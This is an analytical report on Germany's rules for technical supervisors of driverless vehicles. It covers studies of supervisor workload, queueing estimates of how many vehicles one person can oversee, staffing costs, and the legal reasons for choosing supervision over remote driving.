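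Researchers could study this without waiting for large driverless fleets. They could ask participants to supervise a simulated fleet for a full night shift with only two or three requests, then compare their decisions with those made at the start of a day shift. Meanwhile, attention detection, which Gary and colleagues include among their requirements for a remote operator's workplace, might at least reveal that a supervisor has fallen asleep.

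Too little trust in the vehicle can also lead operators to intervene unnecessarily. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, tested an interface that showed operators how likely a vehicle was to need help. A timer started when the vehicle stopped, and an alert appeared after ten seconds. Operators made fewer unnecessary interventions with the alert than without it.

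A German supervisor who mistakes an ordinary stop at a traffic light for a fault and switches off the driving function could strand a shuttle that was about to continue. The alert may help people wait for a sensible moment to intervene, but this doesn't show whether they would notice a vehicle driving dangerously without reporting a problem.

### Several requests at once

In some trials of the seven-screen experiment, participants also did a memory task that stood in for other work, such as a request from a second vehicle. They heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the one before that.

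The memory task did not significantly affect how quickly participants accepted requests, but they took about seven seconds longer to complete a request with the harder version than with the easier one. Completion times with either version did not differ significantly from those without a memory task. The trials without the task always came first, so participants may have become faster through practice, which would have hidden part of the delay caused by the extra work.

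Participants found the harder version more demanding. Their average rating of their own situation awareness fell from 7.6 to 6.0 on a scale from −5 to 13, and their workload rating rose from 6.6 to 10.3 out of 21. These are self-ratings, and a participant who feels well informed can still overlook a cyclist.

A real second request would probably interfere more than the memory task, because participants could listen to the digits while looking at the screens, but nobody can look at two junctions at once. Schrank and colleagues therefore described the measured workload as a lower limit. They cautiously concluded that one person might be able to assist several vehicles, as long as they had to interact with only one at a time.

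Switching between vehicles also takes time because the supervisor has to rebuild situation awareness after each switch. Dix and colleagues cited a study in which operators of search-and-rescue robots spent 30% of their time working out the robot's situation.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of guiding automated vehicles past road works. Its 23 participants handled requests for help from up to four vehicles at once. The study tested interface design, so it does not establish four vehicles as a safe limit for a supervisor.

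### Dividing the work between people

Schrank and colleagues recommended giving passenger communication and fleet scheduling to other staff so that the person assessing a manoeuvre can concentrate on it. Schwindt, Heller and colleagues at TU Darmstadt had already proposed a similar idea, with two roles, in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?* (2023). They had no control centres for such vehicles to observe, so they based the roles on a literature review and a workshop with developers.

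In one model, a dispatcher monitors the fleet, talks to passengers and coordinates recovery. When a vehicle needs help with a manoeuvre, the dispatcher passes the request to a teleoperator, who approves a proposal, specifies another manoeuvre or takes direct control. The teleoperator could work for a separate company and serve several fleets. Under German law, the dispatcher could be an assistant, but a technical supervisor working as the teleoperator could not take direct control.

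Because the work is divided, the teleoperator has to understand the scene from the beginning, even though the dispatcher has already looked at it. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of this repeated work. Schwindt and colleagues noted that researchers had hardly studied what information to pass on, or when. They suggested that dispatchers might approve simple manoeuvres themselves if there were many requests, which would avoid some handovers.

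The ATLAS-L4 project developed driverless trucks for German motorways. According to *Atlas-L4*, the final report on its control centre, the system combined monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving, with separate roles for teleoperators, technical oversight and supervisors. *Schlussbericht* (Schulz, Schenkel and Petry, 2025) describes how TU Munich designed ways for the technical supervisor to interact with the truck. WIVW, a research institute in Würzburg, built a simulator in which a teleoperator could drive a virtual truck.

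The project showed that a control centre of this kind is technically feasible. This is useful for operators planning one, but they can't infer from it how often its staff will make the right decision.

### What carries over from remote driving

Much of the research on remote operation concerns people who steer and brake a vehicle from a distance. BASt's *Forschungsbedarf Teleoperation* (2025), a list of open research questions compiled with outside experts, classifies the technical supervisor's role as remote assistance, in which the vehicle drives itself.

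The two activities can look alike. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes them by how the person and the vehicle interact, not by the equipment. An experiment with a steering wheel may therefore still be about assistance if the wheel is only used to show the vehicle a route.

Of the findings on remote driving, those about perception apply best to supervision. Fog, a narrow camera view or a misjudged distance can mislead anyone who relies on a screen, whether they are steering or approving a manoeuvre. Transmission delay matters less for supervision. Dix and colleagues cited aviation research in which pilots could no longer reliably control an aircraft with delays of more than 240 milliseconds, but a supervisor deciding whether a van is parked would hardly notice such a delay. However, an image several seconds old might not show a car that has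 just appeared.

The left-turn experiment lies somewhere in between. Participants did not steer, but they had to choose when to turn in moving traffic, much as a driver does. A German supervisor could instead approve the turn and let the vehicle find a gap, if it were able to. The collision results apply less as the vehicle handles more of the timing.

### The seven recommendations from 2021

Dix and colleagues wrote their analysis while the Ordinance was still a draft. They made seven recommendations, some of which concern the vehicle or the road more than the supervisor.

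| Recommendation | Evidence and developments since |
|---|---|
| Give supervisors enough information for a reliable judgement, for example with cues on the screen; consider limiting their area to about 30 km and testing their local knowledge | DLR's left-turn experiments support on-screen cues; the studies described here did not test the limited area or local knowledge |
| Analyse the demands of the job before setting qualifications | Schwindt and colleagues described the tasks and skills without an experiment; BASt still listed staff requirements as an open question in 2025 |
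| Design the work to protect supervisors' health and give them room to make decisions | DLR measured workload for a few hours, but not the effects of months of shift work |
| Set clear requirements for operating areas | The Ordinance introduced an approval procedure in 2022 |
| Show other road users when a vehicle has been deactivated or is receiving help | The control-room experiments did not test this |
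| Protect passengers' data and secure software updates | This is a legal and technical task that these experiments do not address |
| Have independent organisations monitor the hardware and software, including updates | The experiments do not address this either |

The first recommendation has the best experimental support. Testing local knowledge also deserves a trial, because a supervisor who knows that a street is always blocked during morning deliveries may understand a request faster. But familiarity could make them less careful on the day when something is different.

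### Engineering knowledge or tested ability

Dix and colleagues called the degree requirement premature because nobody had properly analysed the job. Five years later, no experiment has compared engineers with other people on the same supervisory tasks. The seven-screen experiment included only people with the required qualifications. The left-turn experiment did not require those qualifications, but it used a different task. These experiments therefore do not show whether the degree requirement is justified.

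The engineers in the seven-screen experiment learned to use the workplace after exploring it for five to ten minutes and practising with guidance. This suggests that routine approvals may not need years of technical study, although bus drivers might have found the workplace harder to learn. Schrank and colleagues suggested investigating whether people without the required qualifications could do the work.

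The DLR experiments included only traffic situations, so they did not test how people evaluate technical faults, the part of the job where engineering knowledge is most likely to help.

Driving experience alone does not seem to be enough either. Everyone in the left-turn experiment was an active driver, yet the group caused more collisions in fog. Schwindt and colleagues concluded from comparable jobs in air and rail transport that remote operators need to recognise errors quickly, communicate well and cope with sudden stress after quiet periods.

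The strongest evidence so far is about the display rather than the person watching it. The same people had fewer collisions when the display drew boxes around road users, whatever their education. The KBA could therefore improve safety by checking how well a manufacturer's display works in fog and darkness before granting an operating permit.

To settle the question about qualifications, researchers should give the same tasks to engineers, experienced bus drivers and people selected through attention tests. The tasks should include unsafe manoeuvres proposed by the vehicle, technical faults and a long quiet period. Until this has been done, manufacturers could add unsafe proposals and poor visibility to the practical test that assistants must already pass.

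## How many vehicles one person may oversee

German law sets no fixed limit on how many vehicles one technical supervisor may oversee at the same time. A keeper may assign one supervisor two shuttles or fifty, provided the supervisor can fulfil the duties for each. The practical limit depends on how often the vehicles send requests for help, how long each request takes to handle and how long a stopped vehicle can reasonably wait.

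### No number in the Act or the Ordinance

The Road Traffic Act sets no ratio of vehicles to supervisors, and one person can supervise many vehicles at once. The consolidated text of the Ordinance from the Bundesministerium der Justiz gives no number of vehicles in sections 13 and 14, where a ratio would most naturally appear, or in the three annexes.

The Ordinance allows for fleets. Under section 7(3), the authority can approve an operating area for several identical vehicles together, and the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr confirmed in its reasons for the Ordinance that several vehicles may share one area.

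One supervisor can oversee many vehicles because nobody has to watch them continuously, a principle already in the German government's 2021 bill. A supervisor who had to follow every journey on a screen could hardly cover more than one or two vehicles.

Number 14 of Annex 1 also limits the supervisor's workload by allowing a vehicle to need the supervisor only in exceptional situations. A shuttle that needs help every two hours makes eight requests in a 16-hour day, which is hard to call exceptional. The KBA could raise this when it examines the vehicle for the operating permit, although the annex doesn't define how rare requests must be.

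The manufacturer could also set a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. The limit would fit in the operating manual, which Annex 3 requires to describe the roles, rights and duties of the people who run the vehicle. The KBA examines the manual and can attach conditions to the operating permit under section 4(2). However, a manufacturer that sells the same shuttle to a quiet town and a busy city can't know how many requests supervisors will receive in each.

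### Duties that limit the number

The duties to deactivate a vehicle and to contact its passengers without delay both limit how many vehicles one person can oversee. Deactivation probably has little effect, because it takes a few seconds and the supervisor can interrupt other work for it. Talking to passengers takes longer, and if two shuttles stop in the same minute, one group has to wait until the supervisor has finished with the other.

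A supervisor who is busy with one vehicle isn't necessarily at fault for keeping another waiting. But if this happens regularly, the keeper has too few people on duty, and the keeper is responsible for that under section 1f(1) of the Act.

The requirement that the vehicle signal early enough for a decision is useful only if a supervisor is free to respond. If a shuttle sends its request 30 seconds before it needs an answer and the supervisor is busy for the next three minutes, the shuttle will stop safely but block the lane.

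### What the authority can check and order

When applying for approval of an operating area, the keeper declares under section 8(1) number 3 of the Ordinance that its staff and equipment meet the requirements of sections 13 and 14. Under section 9(1) number 3, the authority may grant approval only if they actually meet those requirements. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr expected the authority to check this using the keeper's declaration, the criminal record certificates and the register extracts.

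These documents show whether the supervisors are qualified and reliable, but not whether there are enough of them. The ministry seems to have expected this check to be small. It estimated that examining staff documents would cost each federal state about €2,000 a year, assuming five new operating areas per state. That is €400 per area, or roughly a day's work, compared with over €58,000 per area for examining the roads and the vehicle's ability to handle them.

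If an authority thinks one supervisor is too few for 50 shuttles, sections 13 and 14 also give it little basis for a refusal, since a single suitable person satisfies their wording. Section 8(1) number 2 is more useful because it requires that releases be possible at any time, although a keeper could argue that this concerns the technical connection and not the number of staff. The best basis is probably section 9(2) number 3, which requires that the vehicles impair neither the safety nor the smooth flow of traffic. A shuttle that stands in a lane for ten minutes because nobody is free to answer clearly impairs the flow.

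Section 9(5) allows the authority to attach conditions to an approval at any time if they are necessary to ensure that the requirements for approval are met. It could set a maximum number of vehicles for each person on duty, a maximum waiting time, or a minimum number of people during the morning peak. If the keeper ignores such a condition and this could endanger people or traffic, the authority must revoke the approval under section 10(1) number 1.

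A ratio of vehicles to supervisors that was reasonable at the start may become unreasonable as the fleet grows. The authority will learn how many vehicles there are, because section 11(6) requires the registration office to report every new registration to it. It may not learn that the number of staff has fallen, because the duty to report staff changes under section 9(7) doesn't expressly cover a supervisor who leaves and is not replaced. The keeper would have to report the departure only if it counted as a change in the conditions for approval, and might reasonably think it didn't as long as one qualified person remained.

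Bitkom wants it to be easier to extend an operating area to neighbouring streets when the use of the vehicles and the safety concept stay the same. At present, it objects, each extension can amount to a new approval, with changes to all the documents. Its complaint about paperwork is fair, but new streets can change the supervisor's workload even if the vehicles and the timetable stay the same. One shopping street full of delivery vans might produce more requests to the supervisor than the rest of the area. A simplified procedure should therefore still include an updated estimate of the number of requests.

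### A queueing example

Suppose one supervisor covers 20 vehicles, each vehicle sends a help request every two hours on average, and each request takes the supervisor an average of three minutes. The fleet then sends 10 requests an hour on average, which keeps the supervisor busy half the time.

This sounds comfortable, but requests don't arrive at even intervals. Two may come within a minute, followed by a quiet quarter of an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula if requests arrive at random and the handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are short and a few are long:

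mean wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number the supervisor can handle per hour. With λ = 10 and μ = 20, the mean wait before the supervisor looks at a request is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 hours, or three minutes. Half the vehicles get an immediate response, but about 22% wait more than five minutes and 9% wait more than ten.

If two supervisors share the requests from 40 vehicles, the ratio is still 20 to 1 and each supervisor is still busy half the time, but the mean wait falls to one minute. A vehicle waits only if both supervisors are busy, which happens for a third of requests, and then the first supervisor to become free takes it. The wait exceeds five minutes for only 6% of requests.

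A large control room can therefore assign more vehicles to each supervisor than a small one can, without longer waits. If an authority required a response to 95% of requests within one minute, a lone supervisor could cover only two or three vehicles. With the same vehicles and handling times, a team of five could cover about 95 vehicles, or 19 each.

The request rate matters even more. The table shows the result for one supervisor and 20 vehicles, with three minutes per request:

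| Each vehicle asks for help every | Supervisor is busy | Mean wait | Wait of over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 6% of the time | 11 seconds | 1% of requests |
| 4 hours | 25% | 1 minute | 7% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 3 minutes | 22% |
| 90 minutes | 67% | 6 minutes | 38% |
| 75 minutes | 80% | 12 minutes | 57% |
| 1 hour | 100% | The queue keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

The first row uses the only official estimate of how often such vehicles might need attention. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr expected at least 25 fault reports a week from a keeper with four vehicles, which is about 0.9 per vehicle per day, or one every 18 operating hours if the vehicles run 16 hours a day. At this rate, a supervisor could cover almost 180 vehicles and be busy only half the time. But the estimate dates from 2022 and relies on experience with conventional traffic control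 and a few pilot projects. It also counts only fault reports, so a shuttle that often meets parked vans could send far more requests.

The lower rows show how quickly a desk becomes overloaded. If each vehicle requests help every 75 minutes instead of every two hours, requests rise by 60% and the mean wait quadruples. A supervisor who copes well at midday may fall behind every morning when the delivery vans arrive, so an operator should plan for its busiest hour rather than the daily average.

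The model somewhat overestimates the queue for a fleet of only 20 vehicles, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send a second request, and the queue could never contain more than 20. The model also treats every request as equally urgent, whereas a good control room would deal with a shuttle on a level crossing before one in a parking bay.

### Handling time and paperwork

Participants in the German Aerospace Center's experiment with seven screens handled each request in less than a minute. If a real supervisor were equally fast, the mean wait for 20 vehicles that each make a request every two hours would be 12 seconds instead of three minutes. The example allows more time for each request because the supervisor also has to speak to passengers, find out why the vehicle stopped and document the result.

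The documentation could take much longer than the decision. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr estimated that writing reports would cost 80 keepers a total of €1.8 million a year, or about €17 per report. At €32.20 an hour, the rate that fits its estimate for training control-room staff, each report would take about half an hour. If a supervisor wrote every report personally, the number of vehicles needed to fill half their time would fall from almost 180 to about 15.

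Supervisors can usually leave reports until the queue is empty, so the reports needn't delay the vehicles. But a supervisor who puts them off all morning still has to write them, and may by then have forgotten the details. An operator that wants each supervisor to oversee many vehicles should therefore have the software fill in the time, position and error codes, or give some of this work to assistants.

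### When many vehicles stop at once

The formula assumes that requests are independent. This assumption fails when a single cause stops many vehicles at once, such as a mobile network outage, a faulty software update or heavy snow covering the sensors.

Suppose a network failure stops all 20 vehicles. When the connection returns, the supervisor has to investigate each stop before the vehicle can continue. At three minutes per vehicle, the last one leaves after an hour, and the average vehicle waits 28.5 minutes before its turn. Some passengers would also have to wait to talk to the supervisor, although a voice channel to all the vehicles that lets passengers reply would help.

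Sharing the vehicles between supervisors doesn't solve this problem. If 40 vehicles stop and two supervisors deal with them, the last vehicle still leaves after an hour. Clearing 20 vehicles within 15 minutes would take four supervisors, three of whom might have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

The supervisor might be able to save time by investigating the common cause only once. The duty to investigate in section 14(3) of the Ordinance allows one finding about the cause to apply to all the vehicles. The supervisor would still need to check the surroundings of each vehicle, and if this took 30 seconds per vehicle, the last of the 20 would leave after ten minutes. Restarting all the vehicles with a single command would be risky, since a pedestrian may be standing in front of one of them.

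An operator could also call in trained dispatchers or maintenance staff when many vehicles stop. The authority should ask for a plan for this, because the average waiting time on a normal day doesn't show how long recovery would take after a network failure.

### Why trials save no staff

An operator with a testing permit can't use these rules to employ fewer supervisors. Section 16(3) of the Ordinance requires a technical supervisor on site to monitor the vehicle permanently, and someone there must be able to override it. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr explained that test vehicles need stricter rules and that overriding them remotely is not allowed.

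A supervisor may be "on site" without being inside the vehicle. One person might be able to monitor two slow shuttles in the same street, but they probably couldn't override both in time if something went wrong. In practice, each test vehicle will normally need its own supervisor.

The KBA can't waive this, because its power to grant exemptions doesn't cover section 16 of the Ordinance or section 1i of the Road Traffic Act. A testing permit normally lasts up to four years, and the KBA must extend it by two years at a time if the conditions are still met and the trial has gone well. A project can therefore run for many years with at least as many staff as an ordinary bus service.

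The staffing of a trial therefore shows little about the cost of regular operation, but an operator could still use a trial to test how many vehicles one person can oversee. For example, one person in a control room could handle requests from ten vehicles while the people on site monitored them as usual. This would require 11 people for ten vehicles, but the operator would learn how long the queue of requests becomes on real streets.

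Every trial also produces some of the necessary data. The keeper must provide the number and duration of periods when the driving function was in use, and the number and times of releases. Dividing the releases by the hours of use gives a first estimate of the request rate. This estimate may be too low, because a supervisor on site can solve a problem before the vehicle sends a request.

### What a staffing figure counts

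In 2021, some hoped that one person could oversee a dozen buses. In the queueing example, this would be realistic if each bus sent a request every two hours. The supervisor would be busy 30% of the time, requests would wait an average of 77 seconds, and about nine out of ten would get a response within five minutes. If each bus sent a request every half hour, the same supervisor would be overloaded.

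A year later, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr used figures that look much less ambitious. Drawing on interviews with prospective keepers and operators of test routes, it assumed an average of four vehicles per keeper and ten people to train in each operating area, or two and a half people per vehicle.

But this figure counts everyone who needs training, not just the people on duty, so it is not a supervision ratio. Staffing a single desk for 16 hours a day, seven days a week, takes three or four full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. Four conventional buses running for the same hours would need about 14 drivers. The ministry also expected public transport companies to place the role in their existing control centres, where the ten people would have other work.

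Figures from different operators are comparable only if they count the same things. Suppose a control room has one technical supervisor and four assistants on duty for 80 vehicles. The operator could report this as 80 vehicles per supervisor or 16 per person. If a quarter of the vehicles are charging and the operator leaves them out, the second figure falls to 12. It falls further if the operator counts staff who answer passengers' calls or drive out to broken-down vehicles. Staff at a robotaxi company abroad may also do things that a German supervisor is not allowed to do, such as steering vehicles remotely, or may not do tasks that German law requires.

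The ministry's figures also show why a high legal ratio would be of little use to a small operator. An operator with four vehicles needs one person on duty whatever the law allows, so its ratio can't exceed four to one. It could raise its ratio by sharing a control room with neighbouring operators, which the Ordinance doesn't prohibit, provided that the supervisors have trained with the manufacturer of each vehicle.

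### What a higher ratio saves

The main economic argument for driverless vehicles in public transport is that one person can do work that would otherwise require many drivers. The wage rates in the ministry's 2022 estimate, which come from tables for 2017, allow a rough calculation. They put an hour of highly qualified work at €56.40 and an hour of medium-skilled work at €32.20. The table applies the higher rate to the supervisor:

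| Vehicles per supervisor on duty | Supervisor's cost per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | €56.40 |
| 2 | €28.20 |
| 4 | €14.10 |
| 12 | €4.70 |
| 20 | €2.82 |
| 40 | €1.41 |

If a driver costs €32.20 an hour, a supervisor overseeing one vehicle costs more than a driver, and one overseeing two costs slightly less per vehicle. Wages have since risen, but this changes the comparison only if engineers' and drivers' pay rose at different rates.

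Most of the saving comes from the first few vehicles assigned to each supervisor. Going from one vehicle to four saves over €42 per vehicle per hour, while going from 20 to 40 saves only €1.41. In the queueing example, a lone supervisor with 40 vehicles would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing, so an operator would take a large risk of long waits for a small saving.

Other costs matter more when each supervisor oversees many vehicles. The ministry estimated that the extended daily checks of 320 vehicles would cost €3.9 million a year, or about €33 per vehicle per day. That is about €2 for each hour of a 16-hour day. With 27 vehicles per supervisor, the daily check costs as much as the supervision. An operator at that point would save more by making the checks faster than by assigning more vehicles to each supervisor.

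The calculation leaves out the people who drive to stopped vehicles, and their cost may be harder to reduce than that of supervisors. A supervisor can deal with the next request in a few minutes, but an assistant who has to cross town and wait for a recovery truck may be away for over an hour.

### A fixed cap or evidence from each operator

Parliament or the ministry could end the uncertainty with a fixed cap, such as 20 vehicles per person on duty. Anyone could check it by counting vehicles and people, and it would be the same in all 16 federal states. Such an easy check would help the authorities, who have little experience with control rooms and were expected by the ministry to spend only about a day on the staff documents. A cap would also protect supervisors whose employers want them to oversee more vehicles, and it would limit how long a recovery can take when a whole fleet stops.

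No single limit on vehicles per supervisor suits every fleet. With 20 vehicles, a supervisor may be busy 6% of the time or overloaded, depending on how often the vehicles request help. A cap low enough for the worst vehicles would waste the time of people who supervise better ones. It would also give manufacturers less reason to reduce requests, since operators would need just as many staff for vehicles that rarely request help. Nor would it account for shared queues, which let five supervisors cover far more vehicles each than one supervisor working alone.

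Alternatively, each operator could justify its own ratio with evidence. It would submit its request rate at the busiest time of day, the distribution of its handling times, the resulting waits, and a plan for vehicles stopping simultaneously. The authority could then approve, for example, 8 vehicles per person in one town and 60 in another.

This is better in principle, but it relies on figures that the operator produces and the authority may struggle to judge. An operator could count only requests for manoeuvres and leave out passengers' calls, or report an average that hides long waits in the morning. The data that keepers must store by law are of limited help, because Annex 2 to the Ordinance includes the time of each release but not the time at which the vehicle asked for it. An authority might be able to work out the wait from the recorded speed, which shows when the vehicle stopped,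 but adding the time of the request to the list would be simpler. The evidence also goes out of date, because a software update can raise or lower the request rate overnight.

Existing law allows the authority to combine the two approaches. It could begin with a low cap as a condition under section 9(5), such as five vehicles per person, and raise it once the operator has several months of data from the streets where it operates. The same provision allows an initial ban on carrying passengers, so the operator could collect the first data with empty vehicles. After that, a limit on waiting times would be more useful than a limit on vehicles. The authority could require a response to 95% of requests within a set time, measured in the busiest hour, and reduce the permitted number of vehicles if the operator misses the target.

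The ministry would still have to define some common terms, such as what counts as a request and when the wait begins. Otherwise, each state might measure something different, making it harder to compare operators and to reach the EU-wide approval that Bitkom wants in the long term. A national cap would be worth considering if authorities turn out to be unable to assess the evidence, but it should apply to the whole team on duty, not to each supervisor separately.

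## Why the law chose supervision over remote driving

A technical supervisor can oversee 20 vehicles only because the supervisor drives none of them. The 2021 reform could instead have allowed remote driving, in which a driver in a control room uses a steering wheel, pedals and live video from the road, but it left this out. Germany has allowed remote driving since December 2025, as a trial under a separate ordinance. The published reasons for the 2021 reform explain fairly well why the law needs a technical supervisor, but hardly explain why the supervisor may not steer.

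### A treaty that expects a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is a treaty that sets common traffic rules for Germany and many other countries. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times, and Article 13 requires the driver to keep it under control in all circumstances. A shuttle with nobody at the wheel is hard to reconcile with either article.

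The German government wrote in the reasons for its 2021 bill that a vehicle with an autonomous driving function no longer has a driver, so a human generally has no means of steering it. To make such vehicles compatible with international rules, the law had to introduce a responsible person, the technical supervisor, who could deactivate the vehicle or release manoeuvres from outside.

The government reasoned that the Convention requires somebody to at least be able to switch off an autonomous vehicle. It concluded that the supervisor's power to deactivate the vehicle at any time satisfies the Convention.

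Treating the power to deactivate a shuttle as "control" is a generous reading of the term. A driver chooses the speed and lane and decides when to brake, whereas a supervisor who deactivates a shuttle only ends its journey. The government relied on a UN resolution to justify accepting deactivation as a substitute for driving.

### The 2018 resolution

On 20 September 2018, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN working party responsible for international traffic rules, adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles (SAE Levels 4 and 5). According to the German federal government, driverless vehicles are compatible with the Vienna Convention and the older Geneva Convention of 1949 if a person can deactivate them, either from inside the vehicle or from any distance outside it, and if the vehicle and its users meet the resolution's other recommendations.

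Such a resolution makes recommendations and cannot amend a treaty. The government also cited it together with an explanation of how it applies under German traffic law, so the phrase about distance may come from that explanation rather than from the resolution. The government's interpretation was still defensible, because the forum that oversees the Convention had clearly accepted that such vehicles would come, but a court could have taken a stricter view.

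Article 34bis was added to the Convention and came into force on 14 July 2022, two weeks after the Ordinance. Under it, a vehicle counts as meeting the requirement for a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical and operating rules, but only within that country. Germany therefore no longer has to argue that a person who can switch the system off is an adequate replacement for a driver.

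In its June 2024 presentation *German Framework for Autonomous Driving*, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport still said that Germany had introduced the supervisor to fulfil the Convention and the 2018 resolution, especially on deactivation. This is historically correct but a weak reason for keeping the role today. The better reasons are practical, because somebody has to talk to passengers, judge unusual situations and get a stranded vehicle off the road.

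### Other reasons in the bill

The government insisted that the supervisor be a natural person for a reason separate from the treaty argument. It feared that an institution's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties. Anyone who wants companies to hold the role, as Bitkom does, has to answer this objection.

The government also expected driverless vehicles to reduce accidents, since human error causes the great majority of them and the technology reacts faster. By that reasoning, a remote driver would bring human error back and would also have a poorer view of the road, though the government did not make this comparison itself.

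European vehicle law may also have played a part. The EU's type-approval regulation, as it stood in 2021, was written for vehicles with drivers and set rules for the driver's seat, steering, field of view and crash protection. The government argued that a driverless shuttle was legally more a robot than a motor vehicle as the regulation used the term. Germany could therefore write its own approval rules until the EU did.

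A shuttle steered from a control room would have fitted this argument badly, because a human would still have been driving it. But nothing in the bill confirms that the government excluded remote driving to protect its freedom to legislate. The government could also have approved vehicles that kept a driver's seat under the national rules for small series, which allow exceptions from the EU's technical requirements.

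### "No remote driving"

The exclusion of remote driving was deliberate. In its 2024 slides, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport lists "No driver" and "No remote driving" as separate points of its initial approach, but gives no reason for the second. The slides' timeline for the reform begins in September 2019.

The bill doesn't explain why the law chose supervision over remote driving. Under "Alternatives", the government wrote that there were none, because no international rules for autonomous vehicles existed and waiting would endanger Germany's leading position. It was comparing national legislation with doing nothing, not supervision with remote driving. The government also ruled out overriding a test vehicle remotely, again without explaining why.

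The Bundestag passed the act 17 days after its transport committee heard eight experts on 3 May 2021, which left little time for questions. Kleemann and Arzt called the final readings hasty in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (2021). Nobody mentions the Vienna Convention in the minutes of the hearing, the Bundestag's *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 111. Sitzung* (2021). Remote control came up as a threat when Andreas Wagner, a member for the Left party, said he feared that terrorists could hack driverless vehicles and use them as weapons without risking their own lives.

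Some of the best arguments for supervision nevertheless come from this hearing. Katharina Seifert of DLR warned that no reliable radio interface existed yet, and that an attacker could interrupt a connection even where the network was available. She was criticising the bill, which requires a secure link to the supervisor, but her objection applies much more strongly to remote driving, where the link carries the steering commands.

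Peter Liggesmeyer, a software engineer who heads a Fraunhofer institute, approved of combining a supervisor with a limited operating area because this created an "island of reduced complexity" where existing technology could succeed. He doubted that vehicles could cope with a busy city centre unaided, and expected them to be unsafe, drive very slowly or stop constantly. These are good reasons for the rules Germany adopted, but experts gave them after the government had already chosen its model.

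### What follows from leaving the driving to the vehicle

Under the bill, controlling a vehicle includes its longitudinal and lateral guidance, meaning accelerating, braking and steering. The vehicle does all of this itself throughout an autonomous journey, including while it carries out a manoeuvre that the supervisor has approved.

Supervision therefore depends much less on a fast radio link than remote driving does. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's November 2024 draft of the *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* defines "travel delay" as the distance a vehicle covers without control because data take time to travel between it and the control centre. At 50 km/h, a delay of 300 milliseconds makes this about 4.2 metres, roughly the length of a car. A child could run into the road within that distance, and the remote driver would not have seen the child yet.

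With a supervised shuttle, the same delay doesn't affect the child's safety, because the shuttle detects the danger and brakes by itself. Even if the link fails completely, the shuttle can find a place to stop without help.

The supervisor also doesn't have to watch each journey, which makes large fleets conceivable. At the hearing, the Social Democrat Arno Klare pointed out that 750 air traffic controllers had handled 11,000 flights on 4 July 2019, then the busiest day for air traffic. He asked how many supervisors Berlin would need if a third of its 1.3 million registered cars drove autonomously. Remote driving would require a person for each of those roughly 430,000 cars whenever it moved, whereas the number of supervisors depends on how often the cars need help.

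Martin Schmitz of the VDV, the association of German transport companies, objected that the bill assigned each vehicle its own supervisor, so that a driver would simply sit in the control centre and accompany one vehicle. However, the government's reasons for the bill expressly allowed one supervisor to cover several vehicles. Such a misreading by the transport companies' own expert suggests that the bill did not distinguish very clearly between a supervisor and a relocated driver.

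Choosing supervision also means that a vehicle that can't handle its whole operating area by itself does not qualify for regular operation, even if a remote driver could easily cover the gaps. In slides from June 2024, the ministry reported 91 systems approved for testing, ten of them at roughly Level 4, but gave no figure for operating permits. Five months later, in its draft on remote driving, the ministry conceded that technological hurdles were keeping operators from making full use of the Ordinance.

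### The separate ordinance on remote driving

The rules on remote driving are in the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (StVFernLV) of 16 July 2025. They came into force on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. Another law firm's account, Bird & Bird's *Germany*, describes remote driving as a human driver controlling the vehicle from a control centre over a wireless connection.

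The ministry explained in its draft that it could not simply use the AFGBV because the ordinance's provisions are written for vehicles in which a driverless Level 4 system manages the driving task. In a remotely driven vehicle, a human manages that task much as in an ordinary car, but from outside the vehicle.

The autonomous driving law distinguishes supervision from remote driving throughout. Section 1e(2) number 1 of the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle that can operate without a driver intervening, and a remotely driven car does not meet this requirement because it depends on a driver. The technical supervisor's duties would not cover remote driving either, since they do not include watching the road. The ministry's power to issue the AFGBV comes from section 1j, which concerns vehicles with an autonomous driving function, while its power to issue the remote driving ordinance comes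 from section 6. The remote driving ordinance grants exceptions from the ordinary traffic rules.

The ministry presented remote driving as a possible step toward autonomous vehicles. For example, a remote driver could take over if an autonomous vehicle reached the edge of its operating area. The draft also mentions car-sharing vehicles and remotely driven taxis, neither of which needs an autonomous driving function.

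The right-hand column of the table follows the November 2024 draft, so an operator should check each condition against the final text.

| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver (2024 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the driving task | The vehicle | The person at the control station |
| Who counts as the driver | Nobody, while the autonomous function is driving | The remote driver, while controlling the vehicle or required to do so |
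| Vehicles at the same time | No fixed number | In practice one, because the person has to steer it |
| Driving licence | Valid licence in the vehicle's class | Licence in the vehicle's class for at least three consecutive years |
| Training | Manufacturer's training on the vehicle, plus a technical qualification | Specific training, with proof for the authority |
| Employment | Employee or outside specialist | Valid employment contract with the keeper |
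| Location | Section 14 of the Ordinance prescribes none | In Germany, like the technical equipment |
| Who applies for the technical approval | Normally the manufacturer | The keeper, for each vehicle individually |
| Duration of the rules | No end date | Five years, which the ministry may extend once by five |

The draft's definition of the driver includes anyone who is controlling the vehicle or is required to control it. A remote driver therefore remains the driver even after looking away from the screen or falling asleep, whereas a supervisor may look away from a shuttle that is driving normally.

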